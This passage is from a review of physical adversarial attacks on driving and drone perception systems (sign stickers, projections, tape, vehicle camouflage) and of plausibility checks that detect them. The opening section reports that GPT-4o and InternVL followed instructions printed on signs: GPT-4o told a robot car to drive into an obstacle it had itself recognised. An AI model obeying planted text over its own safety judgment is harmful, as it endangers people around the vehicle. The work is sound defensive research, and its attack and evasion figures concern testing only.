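|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aerial tracking | 0% | 91.0% | 15.0% | 66.5% |
| Driving | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |
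| Drone landing | 0% | 71.4% | 21.9% | 52.2% |

InternVL often gave the harmful answer even when no sign was present, so in the driving task the sign accounts for only about 18 of the 51 percentage points. GPT-4o made far fewer mistakes without a sign but followed the signs more often, which Burbano and colleagues attribute to its better reading. A more capable model can therefore be easier to attack this way.

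In a separate flight simulation, the drone's view changed continuously as it moved. The drone always landed on the clear roof when there was no sign, but with a sign it landed on the roof full of debris in 92% of runs.

The only physical test used a small robot car in a corridor. A second robot stood in front of it as an obstacle, so the right command was to stop, but a printed sign told the car to go ahead. With GPT-4o, the share of commands to proceed rose from 4.3% without a sign to 87.8% with the sign on the obstacle and 92.5% with the sign beside it. With InternVL, it rose from 17.4% to 54.3% with the sign on the obstacle and 42.1% with the sign beside it. These rates measure the models' commands in response to photographs taken by the robot's camera in different positions and lighting, not how often a moving car would collide.

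#### Obeying a text and misperceiving an object

The stickers used by Eykholt and colleagues caused a perception error, in which the network no longer recognised the stop sign. GPT-4o's error was in deciding what to do. It correctly described the corridor, identifying the robot ahead, quoting the sign and stating that driving forward could cause a collision. It then instructed the car to proceed, citing the sign's suggestion that it was safe.

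Comparing the camera's list of objects with the lidar's would reveal no fault, because the obstacle is on both lists, so a different check is needed. A check on the command could compare "proceed" with the detected obstacle and reject the command, regardless of the sign's text.

However, only the driving task involves obedience, because its signs give an instruction. The sign on the roof makes a false claim about safety, and the writing on the civilian car misidentifies the car. The attack succeeded most often in the tracking task, where the models trusted a written label, which is closer to misperception than to obedience. A person might also believe the word "police" on a car.

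The meaning of the words mattered more than their appearance. In the landing task with GPT-4o, attacks succeeded 6.3% of the time with badly chosen words in carefully chosen colours, 25.5% with well-chosen words in plain colours, and 72.8% with well-chosen words in carefully chosen colours. Burbano and colleagues also tried a conventional adversarial patch with no readable text on LLaVA, another vision-language model. A patch covering 5.5% of the image succeeded 10% of the time, and one covering 64% succeeded 40% of the time. The comparison between the patches and the text attacks is only approximate because the models differ.

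Signs also worked in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English, so bystanders might not understand them. Burbano and colleagues did not test any defence. They doubt that blocking all text would help, because a vehicle sometimes has to follow a sign held up by a road worker. Both main models date from 2024 and neither had special training for driving, so the rates could be quite different for newer or specialised models.

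### From a laboratory rate to a car on the road

One successful attack is enough to disprove a claim that an attack is impossible. The laser experiments, for example, showed that a camera without an infrared filter can misread signs in some light. Experiments can also explain an effect, because researchers can change one thing at a time. Burbano and colleagues separated the influence of words and colours this way. The Florida team found the same stereo error in several unrelated systems, which suggests that matching repeated patterns causes it.

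How often an attack would succeed on a deployed product is a different matter. For a false reading to cause a wrong action, several things have to happen in turn:

P(wrong action) = P(wrong reading) × P(reading survives tracking and checks) × P(car acts on it)

Each probability assumes that the previous step has happened. The 84.8% from the stop-sign drive estimates only the first probability, and only for a model that the attacker knew completely. The other two are unknown because the experiment included no tracking, map or vehicle control. If they were 40% and 50%, to take invented values, the attack would cause a wrong action on about 17% of passes.

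Even the first probability is uncertain, because the samples are small. The abstract stickers fooled the first model from all 15 camera positions, but an attack that fails 18% of the time would still succeed in all 15 trials about once in 20 series. The second model's rate of 87.5% comes from a drive-by test with only two recordings, and neighbouring video frames are not independent.

An attack's success rate on the images used to design it can greatly overstate how well it works on new ones. When Burbano and colleagues tailored each landing sign to a single image, it worked 84.4% of the time on that image but only 48.4% of the time on new ones. For a sign designed for many images at once, the success rate fell only from 72.8% to 71.4%.

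Many experiments attack only one sensor. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* that production driving systems mostly combine several sensors, which in principle makes the systems harder to fool as long as the attacker cannot reach all of them. They then studied attacks on the camera and lidar at once. Khan and colleagues later combined false infrared and lidar signals, but only in a simulation. In their survey of 48 studies, they identified limited real-world testing as a gap in the research.

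Reports from the field do not fill this gap. According to USENIX's summary of his opening talk at VehicleSec, the car security specialist André Weimerskirch said that confirmed security incidents were still largely limited to vehicle theft and chip tuning (altering a car's engine software). Attacks on perception may be rare, but some could also be recorded as ordinary errors, because a light leaves no trace and a sticker can pass for graffiti.

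## Tests of physical attacks on products in use

Researchers can test an attack on a car or camera already on sale without knowing how its software works. The result then depends on the whole product, including any tracking and checks that the manufacturer built in. Such tests are rare. Wang and colleagues found six earlier studies that used printed stickers or posters to make a vision model miss real signs or detect false ones. Only two had tested a commercial car, and each used a single car model.

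### Three published attacks on four car models

Wang and colleagues tested four borrowed or rented cars, each a different model, from 2023 and 2024. They list five models (the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson) but do not say which one they did not test. One car recognised only stop signs, two recognised only speed limit signs, and one recognised both, which gives five pairings of car and sign type.

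All three were hiding attacks and transfer attacks. One was a later version of Eykholt and colleagues' stop-sign attack, adapted to object detectors. The others came from Zhao and colleagues' *Seeing isn't Believing* (2019) and Jia and colleagues' *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles* (2022). None of these teams had published its code, so Wang and colleagues rebuilt the attacks with advice from the original researchers. On the kind of model used in each original paper, the rebuilt attacks had success rates of 60.5%, 84.5% and 98.7%, compared with published rates of 63.5%, 60.5% and 98.8%. Poor copying is therefore unlikely to explain the failures that followed.

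The researchers prepared each attack on two freely available object detectors, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN. They tested all 30 combinations of three attacks, two detectors and five pairings of car and sign, driving each combination three times. The tests took place on the roof of a car park on sunny afternoons. Each run started about 50 metres from the sign, at 5 mph (8 km/h). An attack counted as successful if the car failed to show the sign when the driver needed it, meaning before the car reached a stop sign or as it passed a speed limit sign.

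The cars showed the unaltered signs in every run. The attacks mostly failed:

| Attack | Transfer rate in the original paper | Successful combinations | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eykholt and colleagues | 18.9% | 1 of 10 | 3 of 30 |
| Zhao and colleagues | 46.1% | 1 of 10 | 3 of 30 |
| Jia and colleagues | 89.8% | 0 of 10 | 0 of 30 |
| All three | 51.6% (average) | 2 of 30 (6.67%) | 6 of 90 |

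Both successful combinations hid the stop sign in all three runs from the same car, the one that recognises both stop signs and speed limit signs. That car still recognised every altered speed limit sign. The attack with the best published transfer rate never worked, although Jia and colleagues had reported a success against an unnamed commercial car.

So a low average can hide a complete failure of one function in one product, and the 6.67% figure does not describe how that car performed. Wang and colleagues point out that the car's stop-sign recognition was easier to fool than the research models, since the two attacks that beat it had transferred to those models less than half the time. They could not determine why, but they suggest that the manufacturer may have tuned the system to avoid false alarms, or that the system may use an older model design.

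#### How far the result reaches

Three runs per combination are too few to estimate any single combination's success rate precisely. An attack that works 37% of the time would succeed in all three runs about 5% of the time, and one that works 63% of the time would fail in all three about as often. Wang and colleagues explain that the tests already took more than two hours per car, and that the light would have changed too much during 30 runs per combination.

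The tests took place only in bright daylight and at walking pace. A car takes 22 seconds to cover 50 metres at 5 mph but less than 4 seconds at 30 mph, so the slow tests gave the cameras far more chances to recognise each sign. Hiding attacks might work better at normal speed.

Wang and colleagues also give a generous estimate of how many cars the result covers: 33.2% or more of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. They counted all sales of the five brands on their list, including one they did not test, and treated every model of a brand as if it had the same system.

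The cars were tested on the roof of a car park, where no map lists a stop sign, so map data cannot be why the attacks failed. The cars also accepted the unaltered signs there every time, so none of them required a matching map entry before showing a sign to the driver. Wang and colleagues searched the makers' websites and manuals. For 12 of the 13 brands that offer sign recognition, including all those tested, they found no mention of any source other than the camera.

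The researchers reported the results to the makers of all four cars and agreed not to identify the models. The paper mentions no changes to the cars.

### Sign memory

While investigating the low success rate, Wang and colleagues found that three of the four cars keep signs in memory. They parked each car, displayed a sign at the roadside for one or three seconds, and then hid it. After 20, 40 or 60 seconds, they drove the car past the place where the sign had been.

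In every run, these three cars behaved as if the sign were still there. The one that recognises stop signs kept the stop sign on its display until it had passed the place where the sign had been. All three displayed the speed limit only after passing that sign's former position. They kept the sign in memory for at least 60 seconds, the longest wait in the test, whereas ordinary tracking software typically drops an object within three seconds of last detecting it. The fourth car did not retain the stop sign in any run.

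The design makes sense for ordinary driving, because a lorry may block the view of a sign, and a new speed limit should take effect at the sign, not 50 metres before it. The design relies on a detected sign staying where it is, which is true of a steel plate on a post but not of a projected image.

#### What memory does to hiding and appearing attacks

In a simplified model, the approach to a sign consists of n moments, each just long enough for the car to detect and store a sign. The attack succeeds at each moment with probability p, independently of the others.

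A hiding attack has to succeed at every moment, because a single detection is enough for the car to remember the sign:

P(hiding works) = pⁿ

An appearing attack fails only if it fails at every moment, which has a probability of (1 − p)ⁿ. So

P(appearing works) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Success at each moment (p) | Moments (n) | Hiding attack | Appearing attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 35% | almost 100% |
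| 0.5 | 5 | 3% | 97% |
| 0.1 | 10 | almost 0% | 65% |

If an attack has a probability p = 0.9 of working at any one moment, and an approach has ten moments, the car's memory stops about two thirds of hiding attacks but almost no appearing attacks. Even at p = 0.1, an appearing attack makes the car store a false sign on most approaches.

In practice, the outcomes at different moments are not independent. If all ten moments always had the same outcome, both kinds of attack would succeed 90% of the time and memory would make no difference. But success also varies with distance, which can widen the gap between hiding and appearing attacks. Wang and colleagues give the example of an attack that never works in one half of the approach and always works in the other. Its average success rate is 50%, but against a car with memory, a hiding attack of this kind would always fail and an appearing attack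 would always succeed.

Their own formula therefore uses a separate success rate for each range of distances. With f₁, f₂ and so on for these rates, the chance that a hiding attack works is

f₁ᵏ · f₂ᵏ · f₃ᵏ · …, with k = L / (v · t)

Here L is the length of each range, v is the car's speed, and t is the time the car needs to store a sign, so k is the number of moments in each range. Wang and colleagues printed the three attacks, measured them outdoors on research models that the attacker knew completely, and put the results into the formula for speeds of 25 to 35 mph.

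| Hiding attack | Average over all distances | Weakest range | Whole approach, with memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eykholt and colleagues | 56.8% | 10.0% (5–10 m) | 6.6% |
| Zhao and colleagues | 87.1% | 56.6% (5–10 m) | 45.1% |
| Jia and colleagues | 47.5% | 3.1% (15–20 m) | 5.2% |

Eykholt and colleagues' attack worked almost every time beyond 20 metres, but that hardly helps the attacker if the car recognises the sign at 10 metres. When Wang and colleagues tested the attacks on six research models unknown to the attacker, the average success rate was 39.1% measured by distance and 12.6% measured over the car's whole approach to the sign.

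Zhao and colleagues' study also included an appearing attack, which was weaker than their hiding attack when averaged over all distances. When the calculations included memory, the appearing attack was stronger, reaching 87.6% on the known model and 64.2% on unknown ones, compared with 45.1% and 12.4% for the hiding attack. Wang and colleagues did not try appearing attacks on the four cars, so their study does not show how often those cars would store a false sign.

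#### Whether memory explains the failed attacks

Wang and colleagues call sign memory a potential major factor in the low success rate, and the calculated 12.6% is much closer to the 6.67% they observed than to the 51.6% in the original papers. The results for individual cars fit this explanation less well, because the car without memory resisted every attack and the only car that any attack fooled has memory. The attacks on the car without memory must have failed for another reason, most likely because they did not transfer to that car's model. Four cars are too few to separate the effect of memory from that of poor transfer.

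#### The trade-off

Memory thus helps the car when an attack hides a real sign, but it also makes the car retain a false one. A designer can make the car less likely to store false signs by requiring more detections, but this makes real signs easier to hide. Suppose the car stores a sign only if it detects it in at least six of ten independent moments, rather than just one. An appearing attack that works at 30% of moments would then succeed on 5% of approaches instead of 97%, but a hiding attack that works at 90% of moments would succeed on practically every approach instead of 35%. Which setting is better depends on how much harm each error would do, and this differs between a stop sign and a speed limit.

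The same asymmetry applies to any defence that runs before the memory. It has to work only once during the approach to stop a hiding attack, as Wang and colleagues note, but it has to work every time to stop an appearing attack, because one failure puts the false sign into memory.

A sticker that makes the car read a 30 sign as 80 only has to work from far away if the car keeps its first reading. If a later reading replaces an earlier one, the sticker has to work at close range, just before the car passes the sign. Wang and colleagues left misclassification attacks to future work, so it is unclear which reading the cars keep.

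### McAfee's altered speed limit sign

The best-known earlier test of a product is a misclassification attack much like the street case. In 2020 the security company McAfee published 18 months of research on the camera system made by Mobileye, a supplier of driver assistance technology. The researchers used a 2016 Tesla Model S and a 2016 Model X, both with Mobileye's EyeQ3 chip.

The researchers first designed stickers to fool their own webcam image classifier. The stickers also worked on the Teslas, almost immediately and very reliably. The researchers then removed stickers one by one to see when the attack would stop working, and found that a single short piece of black tape was enough to make the car display 85 mph instead of 35. Many people who saw the sign did not notice the alteration.

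So the product was easier to fool than the laboratory model, as with the stop signs in Wang and colleagues' test. The final version of the attack used tape on a sign, which anyone can apply without the mathematics behind adversarial examples.

McAfee then tested whether the car would act on the reading. On these Teslas, the driver could set the cruise control to the detected speed limit by tapping a lever twice. When the driver did this after the camera had misread the sign, the car began to accelerate towards 85 mph. MIT Technology Review's *Hackers can trick a Tesla into accelerating by 50 miles per hour* reported that both cars sped up by 50 mph. But according to McAfee, the driver braked well before the car reached its target speed, and the effect seemed to occur only when the driver first switched on the cruise control in this way.

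A wrong display therefore led to a wrong action only with the driver's help. Fortune (2020) made the same point and added that manufacturers were starting to combine sign recognition with maps. A map check should easily catch this error, because the false reading was 50 mph above the true limit. McAfee's Steve Povolny told Fortune that he thought attackers were quite unlikely to use the method before cars became truly autonomous.

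McAfee told Tesla and Mobileye about its research in the autumn of 2019. According to McAfee, both companies welcomed it, but neither planned to fix the system in cars already on the road. Mobileye said that newer versions of its camera dealt with the problem. McAfee tried the attack on one 2020 car with the latest version and it failed, though McAfee describes this test as very limited. Tesla's newest cars at that time no longer used Mobileye's technology and did not appear to recognise traffic signs at all.

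Mobileye also replied publicly that human drivers can be fooled too, according to Claims Journal's *Electrical Tape on Sign Tricked a Tesla Into Speeding in a Test* (2020). This is a fair point about a digit altered with tape, but it is less convincing as a defence of the system's reading, because a driver who glanced at a sign and saw 85 on a 35 mph road would probably doubt it.

### Projected signs

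Cyber@BGU's *Signs from above* describes an appearing attack by a team that included Ben Nassi. A Renault Captur with a Mobileye 630 Pro driver assistance device drove down a narrow street on a university campus. A drone projected a speed limit sign onto a building, and the device alerted the driver that the limit had changed from 30 to 90 km/h.

The car's speed did not change, because the 630 Pro only informs the driver and cannot steer, brake or accelerate. The demonstration shows that the device accepted a flat image on a wall as a traffic sign, but not how often it would do so. Nassi and colleagues examined such projections, which they call phantoms, more fully in *Phantom of the ADAS* (2020), which also covered Tesla's driver assistance.

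As in the street case, a map or lidar could have exposed this sign. But a check for sudden changes in the reading would not have helped much, because the limit also changes suddenly at a genuine sign.

Sign memory could make projections more dangerous. In Wang and colleagues' test, a real sign had to be visible for only one second, and the cars still had it in memory a minute later. If a projection works equally well, an attacker could switch it off long before the car reaches the spot. The projection would then be missing from a second camera image, and neither a second look nor a driver checking the wall would reveal it, but the car would still be set to apply the false limit. Nobody has reported combining projections with sign memory on the cars that Wang and colleagues tested.

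### A patterned car and Flock's cameras

Hiding attacks on products have been tested with cars as well as signs. Flock is an American company whose roadside cameras read number plates and record a vehicle's make, model, colour and visible damage. In August 2026, the security researcher Bill Swearingen covered a 2009 Toyota Yaris with a printed pattern and drove it past a Flock camera at Def Con, a hacking conference in Las Vegas. Carscoops' *A Hacker Wrapped A Toyota And Flock's Cameras Couldn't Tell* reported that the camera recorded the Yaris but did not classify it as a car.

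This account comes from Swearingen, who told the news site TechCrunch, "We proved it was effective". TechSpot repeated the statement and his claims that he had run about 31 million tests and that his patterns had defeated all 11 open-source detection programs he tried. He has a commercial interest in the result because he sells clothing with such patterns through a crowdfunding campaign.

The project's own data support a more cautious claim. According to Assodigitale's *A Def Con un pattern inganna le telecamere Flock*, the published scores come from digital tests that simulate printing and filming, and the attacker had full access to the models. The best pattern against a detector taken from a real camera prevented detection in 148 of 240 cases, or 61.7%. The millions of tests therefore measure how long the search took, not how often a wrapped car escapes detection. Centrum.cz's *Vzor vytištěný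 na fólii ošálí AI v dopravních kamerách* adds that no single pattern fooled all 11 models and that nobody had independently audited the Flock test.

More detail came in September, when Donut Media, the YouTube channel that had helped to wrap the Yaris, showed its tests. Carscoops' *You Can Hide From Flock's Cameras* (2026) describes three stages:

| State of the car | Result |
|---|---|
| No wrap | Detected, with a confidence above 90% |
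| Pattern on the body | Still detected |
| Pattern on the body and windows | Camera did not trigger |

At times, the pattern on the body seemed to have no effect. The attack worked only once the wrap also covered the windows and blocked the driver's view. Carscoops and TechSpot do not mention this condition in their August reports. Carscoops suggests that the camera also responds to details such as the wheels and the car's heat, which a pattern on the bodywork would not change.

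Swearingen says the camera saves a picture only if its confidence score for a vehicle is at least 75%. If so, the pattern only had to lower the score from above 90% to below 75%, not make the car look like something else. Flock could lower the threshold, but the camera would then react more often to things that are not cars.

A few passes also cannot show how reliable the effect is. The camera's alert logs would help, but the project has not published them. A camera that sometimes misses normal cars will sometimes miss a wrapped one for the same reasons, so the test also needs a baseline miss rate for normal cars. Jalopnik's *How Camouflage Confuses Flock Cameras And Their Detection Algorithms* mentions that Roseville, California, reported that its Flock cameras read plates correctly only 29% of the time. Reading a plate is harder than noticing a car, so this figure cannot serve as the baseline,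 but it suggests that one should be measured.

The reports by Carscoops, TechSpot and Jalopnik do not include a response from Flock to the test. Swearingen is keeping his strongest patterns private so that camera makers cannot quickly develop defences against them. This also prevents other researchers from repeating his tests with those patterns.

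## Experiments on plausibility checks for machine perception

Most carmakers that offer sign recognition mention only the camera as the source of the reading. Researchers have built checks that compare a camera reading with other evidence, such as the object's movement, the output of a second model, the view from a neighbouring camera or data from another sensor. They tested these checks mostly on recorded or simulated video and ran only a few trials on the road.

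### An object's label against its movement

PercepGuard, the check by Man and colleagues, uses the tracking software's output instead of the image. For each object, the tracker supplies a label and a series of bounding boxes, one per image, each described by the two coordinates of its centre, its height and its width. A small neural network receives the boxes in order and predicts the type of object from them alone. If the prediction differs from the label, PercepGuard raises an alarm.

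The network learns typical patterns from dashcam videos. A pedestrian's box is usually tall and narrow, and it drifts towards the edge of the image as the car approaches. The box of a car ahead is wider and tends to stay near the centre. If a patch makes the object detector label the car ahead as a person, the boxes still look like those of a car.

A single image would often not be enough for this comparison, because some situations can be told apart only over time. For example, a "person" in the middle of the image could be someone crossing in front of a waiting car, or a mislabelled vehicle that the car is following.

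#### False alarms

PercepGuard had a false alarm rate of 5% on BDD100K, a collection of American dashcam videos, and 8% on videos from the driving simulator Carla. Man and colleagues attribute the higher rate on Carla to an object detector trained on real photographs. These rates are per tracked object, so a car that tracks 20 objects a minute would get about one false alarm a minute at the 5% rate.

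The patterns also depend on where the videos come from. Man and colleagues advise against training PercepGuard on American videos and then using it in Britain, where cars drive on the other side of the road. When they trained it in the simulator and tested it on the real videos, its false alarm rate rose to 17%.

PercepGuard needed about five images to reach a stable verdict. Man and colleagues equate this with 0.17 seconds, assuming a camera that takes 30 images a second. But their test videos had only five images a second, so five images covered almost a second of movement. At 30 images a second, objects move much less from one image to the next, so the check might need more images.

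#### Informed attackers

Man and colleagues tested patches that make the object detector label a car as a person. They added the patches to the videos digitally and compared attackers who did not know about PercepGuard with attackers who knew all its parameters.

| Patch, as share of the image | Detection rate, unaware attacker | Detection rate, informed attacker |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 99.6% | 98.7% |
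| 0.9% | 100% | 90.3% |
| 2.1% | 100% | 85.7% |

An informed attacker has to change the shape of the boxes as well as the label. Suppose a car with a camera follows another car at 30 mph (48 km/h). The leading car's box hardly moves in the image. If the attacker makes the box tall and narrow but leaves it in place, the series of boxes looks like a pedestrian standing in front of a stationary car. PercepGuard cannot rule this out, because the boxes do not show how fast the car with the camera is moving.

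Man and colleagues therefore gave the network two more inputs: the car's own speed and the object's speed relative to it. A person, for example, cannot stay just ahead of a car doing 30 mph. They tested this version in the simulator against informed attackers who could also falsify the readings from the additional sensors.

| Sensors the attacker falsifies | Detection rate |
|---|---|
| Camera | 99.4% |
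| Camera and lidar | 97.9% |
| Camera and speed sensor | 85.3% |
| Camera, lidar and speed sensor | 72.7% |

The rise from 85.7% to 99.4% does not isolate the effect of adding the speeds, because the first figure comes from real videos with five labels and the second from simulated videos with three. Man and colleagues give no simulator result for the same patch attack without the speeds.

The differences within the second table are better evidence. Falsifying the speed sensor as well as the camera lowers the detection rate by 14 percentage points, but falsifying the lidar lowers it by only 1.5. Lidar supplies the relative speed, which the network can already estimate from how quickly a box grows or shrinks. The car's own speed is new information, and it is hard to falsify because an attacker would have to get within a few centimetres of the sensor.

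#### Road tests

For the road tests, the researchers mounted a monitor on the back of a pickup truck, or projected images onto the truck from the vehicle behind. They drove in a parking garage and, at night, on a campus street, because sunlight overwhelmed both devices. They later ran PercepGuard on the recordings, and using the car's speed, it detected 43 of 45 attacks. In both misses, the monitor showed a picture of a person while the vehicles were moving at 2 mph (3 km/h), a normal speed for a pedestrian.

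The 45 attacks covered eight combinations of image and device, or about six attacks per combination. Man and colleagues report no false alarm rate for these drives. PercepGuard detected all the informed attacks, partly because the physical patterns made the boxes jump around more than they did in the digital tests.

The researchers also argue that evasion would be expensive. They estimate that an attacker would need a display costing about $40,000, or a projector costing up to $375,000 for use in daylight. These prices apply only to attacks that produce their own light. A large pattern printed on the back of a van needs no projector, and sunlight makes it easier to see, though it can't change while the van is moving.

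PercepGuard doesn't work against hiding attacks because, like some other checks, it needs a reading to examine. Man and colleagues recommend using an alarm to inform the planning software of an anomaly, not to make it ignore the object. At a false alarm rate of 5%, a car that ignored every flagged pedestrian would eventually ignore a real one.

### Size, texture and interactions

An attacker who has to falsify several properties of an object at once should find evasion harder. Yu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *PhySense*, tested this idea with a system that works in five steps:

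1. A model estimates a three-dimensional box for each object from the camera images, which gives its size, position and speed.
2. The system calculates how well the object's size and surface texture fit each possible label.
3. A neural network identifies the object's behaviour, such as turning left, from its recent movement.
4. Fixed rules identify interactions, such as one vehicle following another.
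5. The system chooses the set of labels for the whole scene that best fits all this evidence, and compares it with the object detector's labels.

Interactions help plausibility checks because other road users react to the real object. If the object detector labels a car as a person, the driver behind that car still follows it as they would any other car.

Yu and colleagues tested PhySense on two real driving datasets, nuScenes and KITTI, and on simulated videos from Carla. They added patches and projected patterns digitally and used only objects the detector had labelled correctly before the attack. PhySense detected more than 99% of the wrong labels and usually also found the right one. The false alarm rate was about 5% on nuScenes and Carla and zero on KITTI. Many errors were confusions between cars and trucks, which would seldom change what a car should do.

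To find out which kind of evidence mattered most, the researchers removed one kind at a time, retrained the system, and measured how often it found the correct label for an attacked object.

| Evidence removed | Correct labels |
|---|---|
| None | 98.3% |
| Interactions | 88.6% |
| Texture | 87.0% |
| Behaviour | 83.3% |
| Size | 70.2% |

Size mattered most, which makes sense because a patch does not make a car as small as a pedestrian. But PhySense estimates size from the same camera images that the attack alters. An attack that also caused errors in the three-dimensional model could therefore corrupt both the label and the size estimate used to check it.

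PhySense took 37 milliseconds per input on average, so it could keep up with a camera that takes twenty images a second. In the simulator, the delay shifted the car's path by less than 3 centimetres on average. PhySense ran this fast partly because it reused labels from earlier images if it and the detector had agreed on them.

#### Attackers who know PhySense

Yu and colleagues tested three strategies for informed attackers. The first targeted the texture and behaviour steps, and 12.0% of the resulting patterns got past PhySense at least once. The second used the system's final output to improve the pattern step by step, and 7.0% succeeded at least once. The third was meant to exploit the reuse of earlier labels, but it never succeeded.

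These percentages count patterns that worked at least once, so they are not the share of attacked readings that PhySense would miss. They also depend on the quality of the attacker's search. Parts of PhySense do not allow the usual calculation of which change would help the attack most, so the researchers used a slower search by trial and selection. They acknowledge that an attacker with unlimited time could find better patterns. Carlini and Wagner's re-tests of earlier detectors showed how much stronger a defence can appear when the search is poor.

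For the road tests, Yu and colleagues drove a Tesla Model 3 for 8.6 hours and used its cameras to record target vehicles that carried printed patches, screens or projected patterns. They analysed the recordings with their own object detector, so the tests did not evaluate Tesla's software. PhySense did slightly worse than on the existing datasets because other road users sometimes blocked the view. The informed attacks rarely succeeded under these conditions.

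### Two vision models against each other

Some driving systems run several vision models on the same image. One might draw boxes around objects while another traces their outlines. Chen and colleagues used disagreement between two such models as a plausibility check. The check adds little computation if a car needs both models anyway.

A box and an outline count as a match if they have the same label and overlap by more than a set threshold, for instance 50%. With M for the number of matches, N₁ for the number of objects that the first model finds and N₂ for the number that the second finds, the consistency score C is the harmonic mean of M/N₁ and M/N₂:

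C = 2 · (M/N₁) · (M/N₂) / (M/N₁ + M/N₂)

This simplifies to 2M / (N₁ + N₂). A score of 1 means the models agree on every object. The check flags images that score below a threshold.

| Hypothetical scene | N₁ | N₂ | M | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean street | 10 | 8 | 7 | 0.78 |
| Attack that makes the first model report many false objects | 40 | 10 | 4 | 0.16 |
| One sign with the wrong label in one model | 10 | 10 | 9 | 0.90 |

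The last row shows that the check is weak against sticker attacks. The score covers the whole scene, so one false reading among ten objects lowers it by only 0.1. Chen and colleagues tested one pair in which clean images scored 0.91. A threshold low enough to pass most clean images would therefore probably also pass a busy street scene with a single altered sign. Comparing the models object by object would avoid this, but it would also raise an alarm at every ordinary disagreement.

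#### What an area under the curve of 99.9% means

Chen and colleagues attacked 1,000 images from BDD100K by changing every pixel slightly, which an attacker on the street could not do. They paired each of six models that draw boxes with each of five that trace outlines, for 30 pairs. They report the area under the curve of detection rate against false alarm rate across all thresholds, which is the probability that a randomly chosen attacked image has a lower consistency score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%.

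All pairs exceeded 85%, most exceeded 95%, and the best reached 99.9%. These figures are areas under the ROC curve, not detection rates, which also depend on how many false alarms the engineer accepts. To show how much the detection rate can vary for a given area, we can assume that the scores of clean and attacked images follow bell curves of equal width.

| Area under the curve | Detection rate at 1% false alarms | Detection rate at 5% false alarms |
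|---|---|---|
| 85% | 19% | 43% |
| 95% | 50% | 75% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 99.7% |

Real scores may not follow bell curves, but the table shows that 95% and 99.9% can lead to very different results in practice. Chen and colleagues also report a detection rate of 99.9% for one of the best pairs, but not the corresponding false alarm rate.

#### Why similar models made the better pair

Chen and colleagues found that similar models made the best pairs, even though an attack on one model is less likely to fool a very different one. The pairs with an area of 99.9% had similar designs and backbones. These models agreed closely on clean images, so a low score was unusual. Under attack, both models went wrong, but in different ways. Dissimilar models disagreed more often even on clean images, which made attacks harder to detect.

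This result depends on the errors being uncoordinated, so Chen and colleagues also tested an informed attacker. They gave the attacker's calculation an extra term that rewards agreement between the models.

| Images | Consistency score |
|---|---|
| Clean | 0.91 |
| Attack on the box model only | 0.10 |
| Attack on the outline model only | 0.06 |
| Attack on both, without regard to agreement | 0.34 |
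| Attack on both, with agreement rewarded | 0.52 |

When the attacker put most weight on agreement, the area under the curve fell to 0.95. Under the bell-curve assumption, the check would detect only about 50% of attacks at a false alarm rate of 1%. Chen and colleagues write that the attack could still be improved.

The accuracy figures published with this comparison match a pair with different backbones, not one of the similar pairs that reached 99.9%, so we don't know how well the similar pairs resist an informed attacker. An attacker could well find it easier to coordinate the errors of two similar models, because they respond to the same patterns in the image.

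The physical test used one printed stop sign and a car approaching from 50 metres away. The pattern, which targeted only the box model, hid the sign from that model at 25 and 20 metres, but the outline model still found it, and the check logged an alert. The test shows that the models can give different results for a printed sign. It does not show how the car would have responded, because its driving software did not receive the alert.

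### Neighbouring cameras and successive images

A car's cameras often have overlapping views, so the same object can appear in two images at once. The detector in *AD²* uses a small neural network to compare images from three cameras at two successive moments, both across cameras and over time. It labels the current images as normal or as showing one of three attacks: blur caused by sound waves, stripes caused by electromagnetic interference, or digitally added ghost objects.

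The researchers first used a simulator to measure how these attacks affect two driving programs. In this closed-loop simulation, each steering or braking command changed what the cameras recorded next, so a small error could move the car to a position where the next error was worse. Steady blur lowered one program's driving score from 100 to 0.13 and the other's from 74 to 1.5. Blurring only about two images a second still lowered the first program's score to 36.

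All these drives took place on a single 1.1-kilometre route, and some results look like chance. For example, the second program scored 100 under one form of interference, better than it did without any attack. The experiment shows that such attacks can cause serious failures, but it doesn't give reliable average effects.

The second program has a safety controller that restricts its commands, and the researchers credit this controller with the program's smaller losses under attack. But without an attack, the first program completed the route, while the second made so many unnecessary stops that it ran out of time after 74% of the route.

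The researchers tested the detector separately, on recorded images from the simulator. It identified all 2,670 attacked samples and raised no false alarm on 1,780 normal ones. Three things limit this perfect result:

- The detector had learned from examples of the same three attacks. Two methods that looked only for unusual images, without such examples, detected the blur but none of the ghost objects.
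- No attacker in the test knew about the detector. The researchers argue that evasion would require very precise sound or electromagnetic signals, but they leave this to future work.
- With no false alarms in 1,780 independent samples, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.17%. For a detector that runs twenty times a second, that would be one false alarm every 30 seconds.

The detector was also not connected to the driving programs, so nobody knows whether its alarms would have prevented the failures. The researchers suggest that an alarm could trigger a safe stop, but with one false alarm every 30 seconds, the car would be unusable.

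### Camera against lidar

A camera and a lidar measure different things, so a pattern that fools one often leaves the other unaffected. A car's software can check whether their detections overlap and whether the distances agree. Man and colleagues suggest this cross-check against attacks that hide objects, provided the attacker does not mislead both sensors at once.

The engineer then has to decide what the car should do if only one sensor detects an object. Suppose each sensor misses 5% of real objects, independently of the other, and an attacker can fool only the camera.

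| Rule | Real objects missed without an attack | Hiding attack on the camera | Appearing attack on the camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept an object if either sensor detects it | 0.25% | Fails for 95% of objects | Succeeds |
| Accept an object only if both detect it | 9.75% | Succeeds | Fails unless the lidar also errs |

Neither rule stops both attacks. A third option is to slow down whenever the sensors disagree, but with these numbers they would disagree on 9.5% of real objects even without an attack.

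Ordinary detection failures are a problem for plausibility checks. Yu and colleagues ran a small trial in which PhySense used objects detected by lidar as well as visual information. Its accuracy was 85.6%, well below that of the camera version, because the lidar software sometimes missed objects that nobody had tampered with.

A system can have several sensors without checking them against each other. In the simulated drives in *AD²*, attacks that changed only the camera images still made the driving programs fail badly. These programs combined their inputs inside a neural network trained to drive, and had no separate step to compare the sensors and discount the camera.

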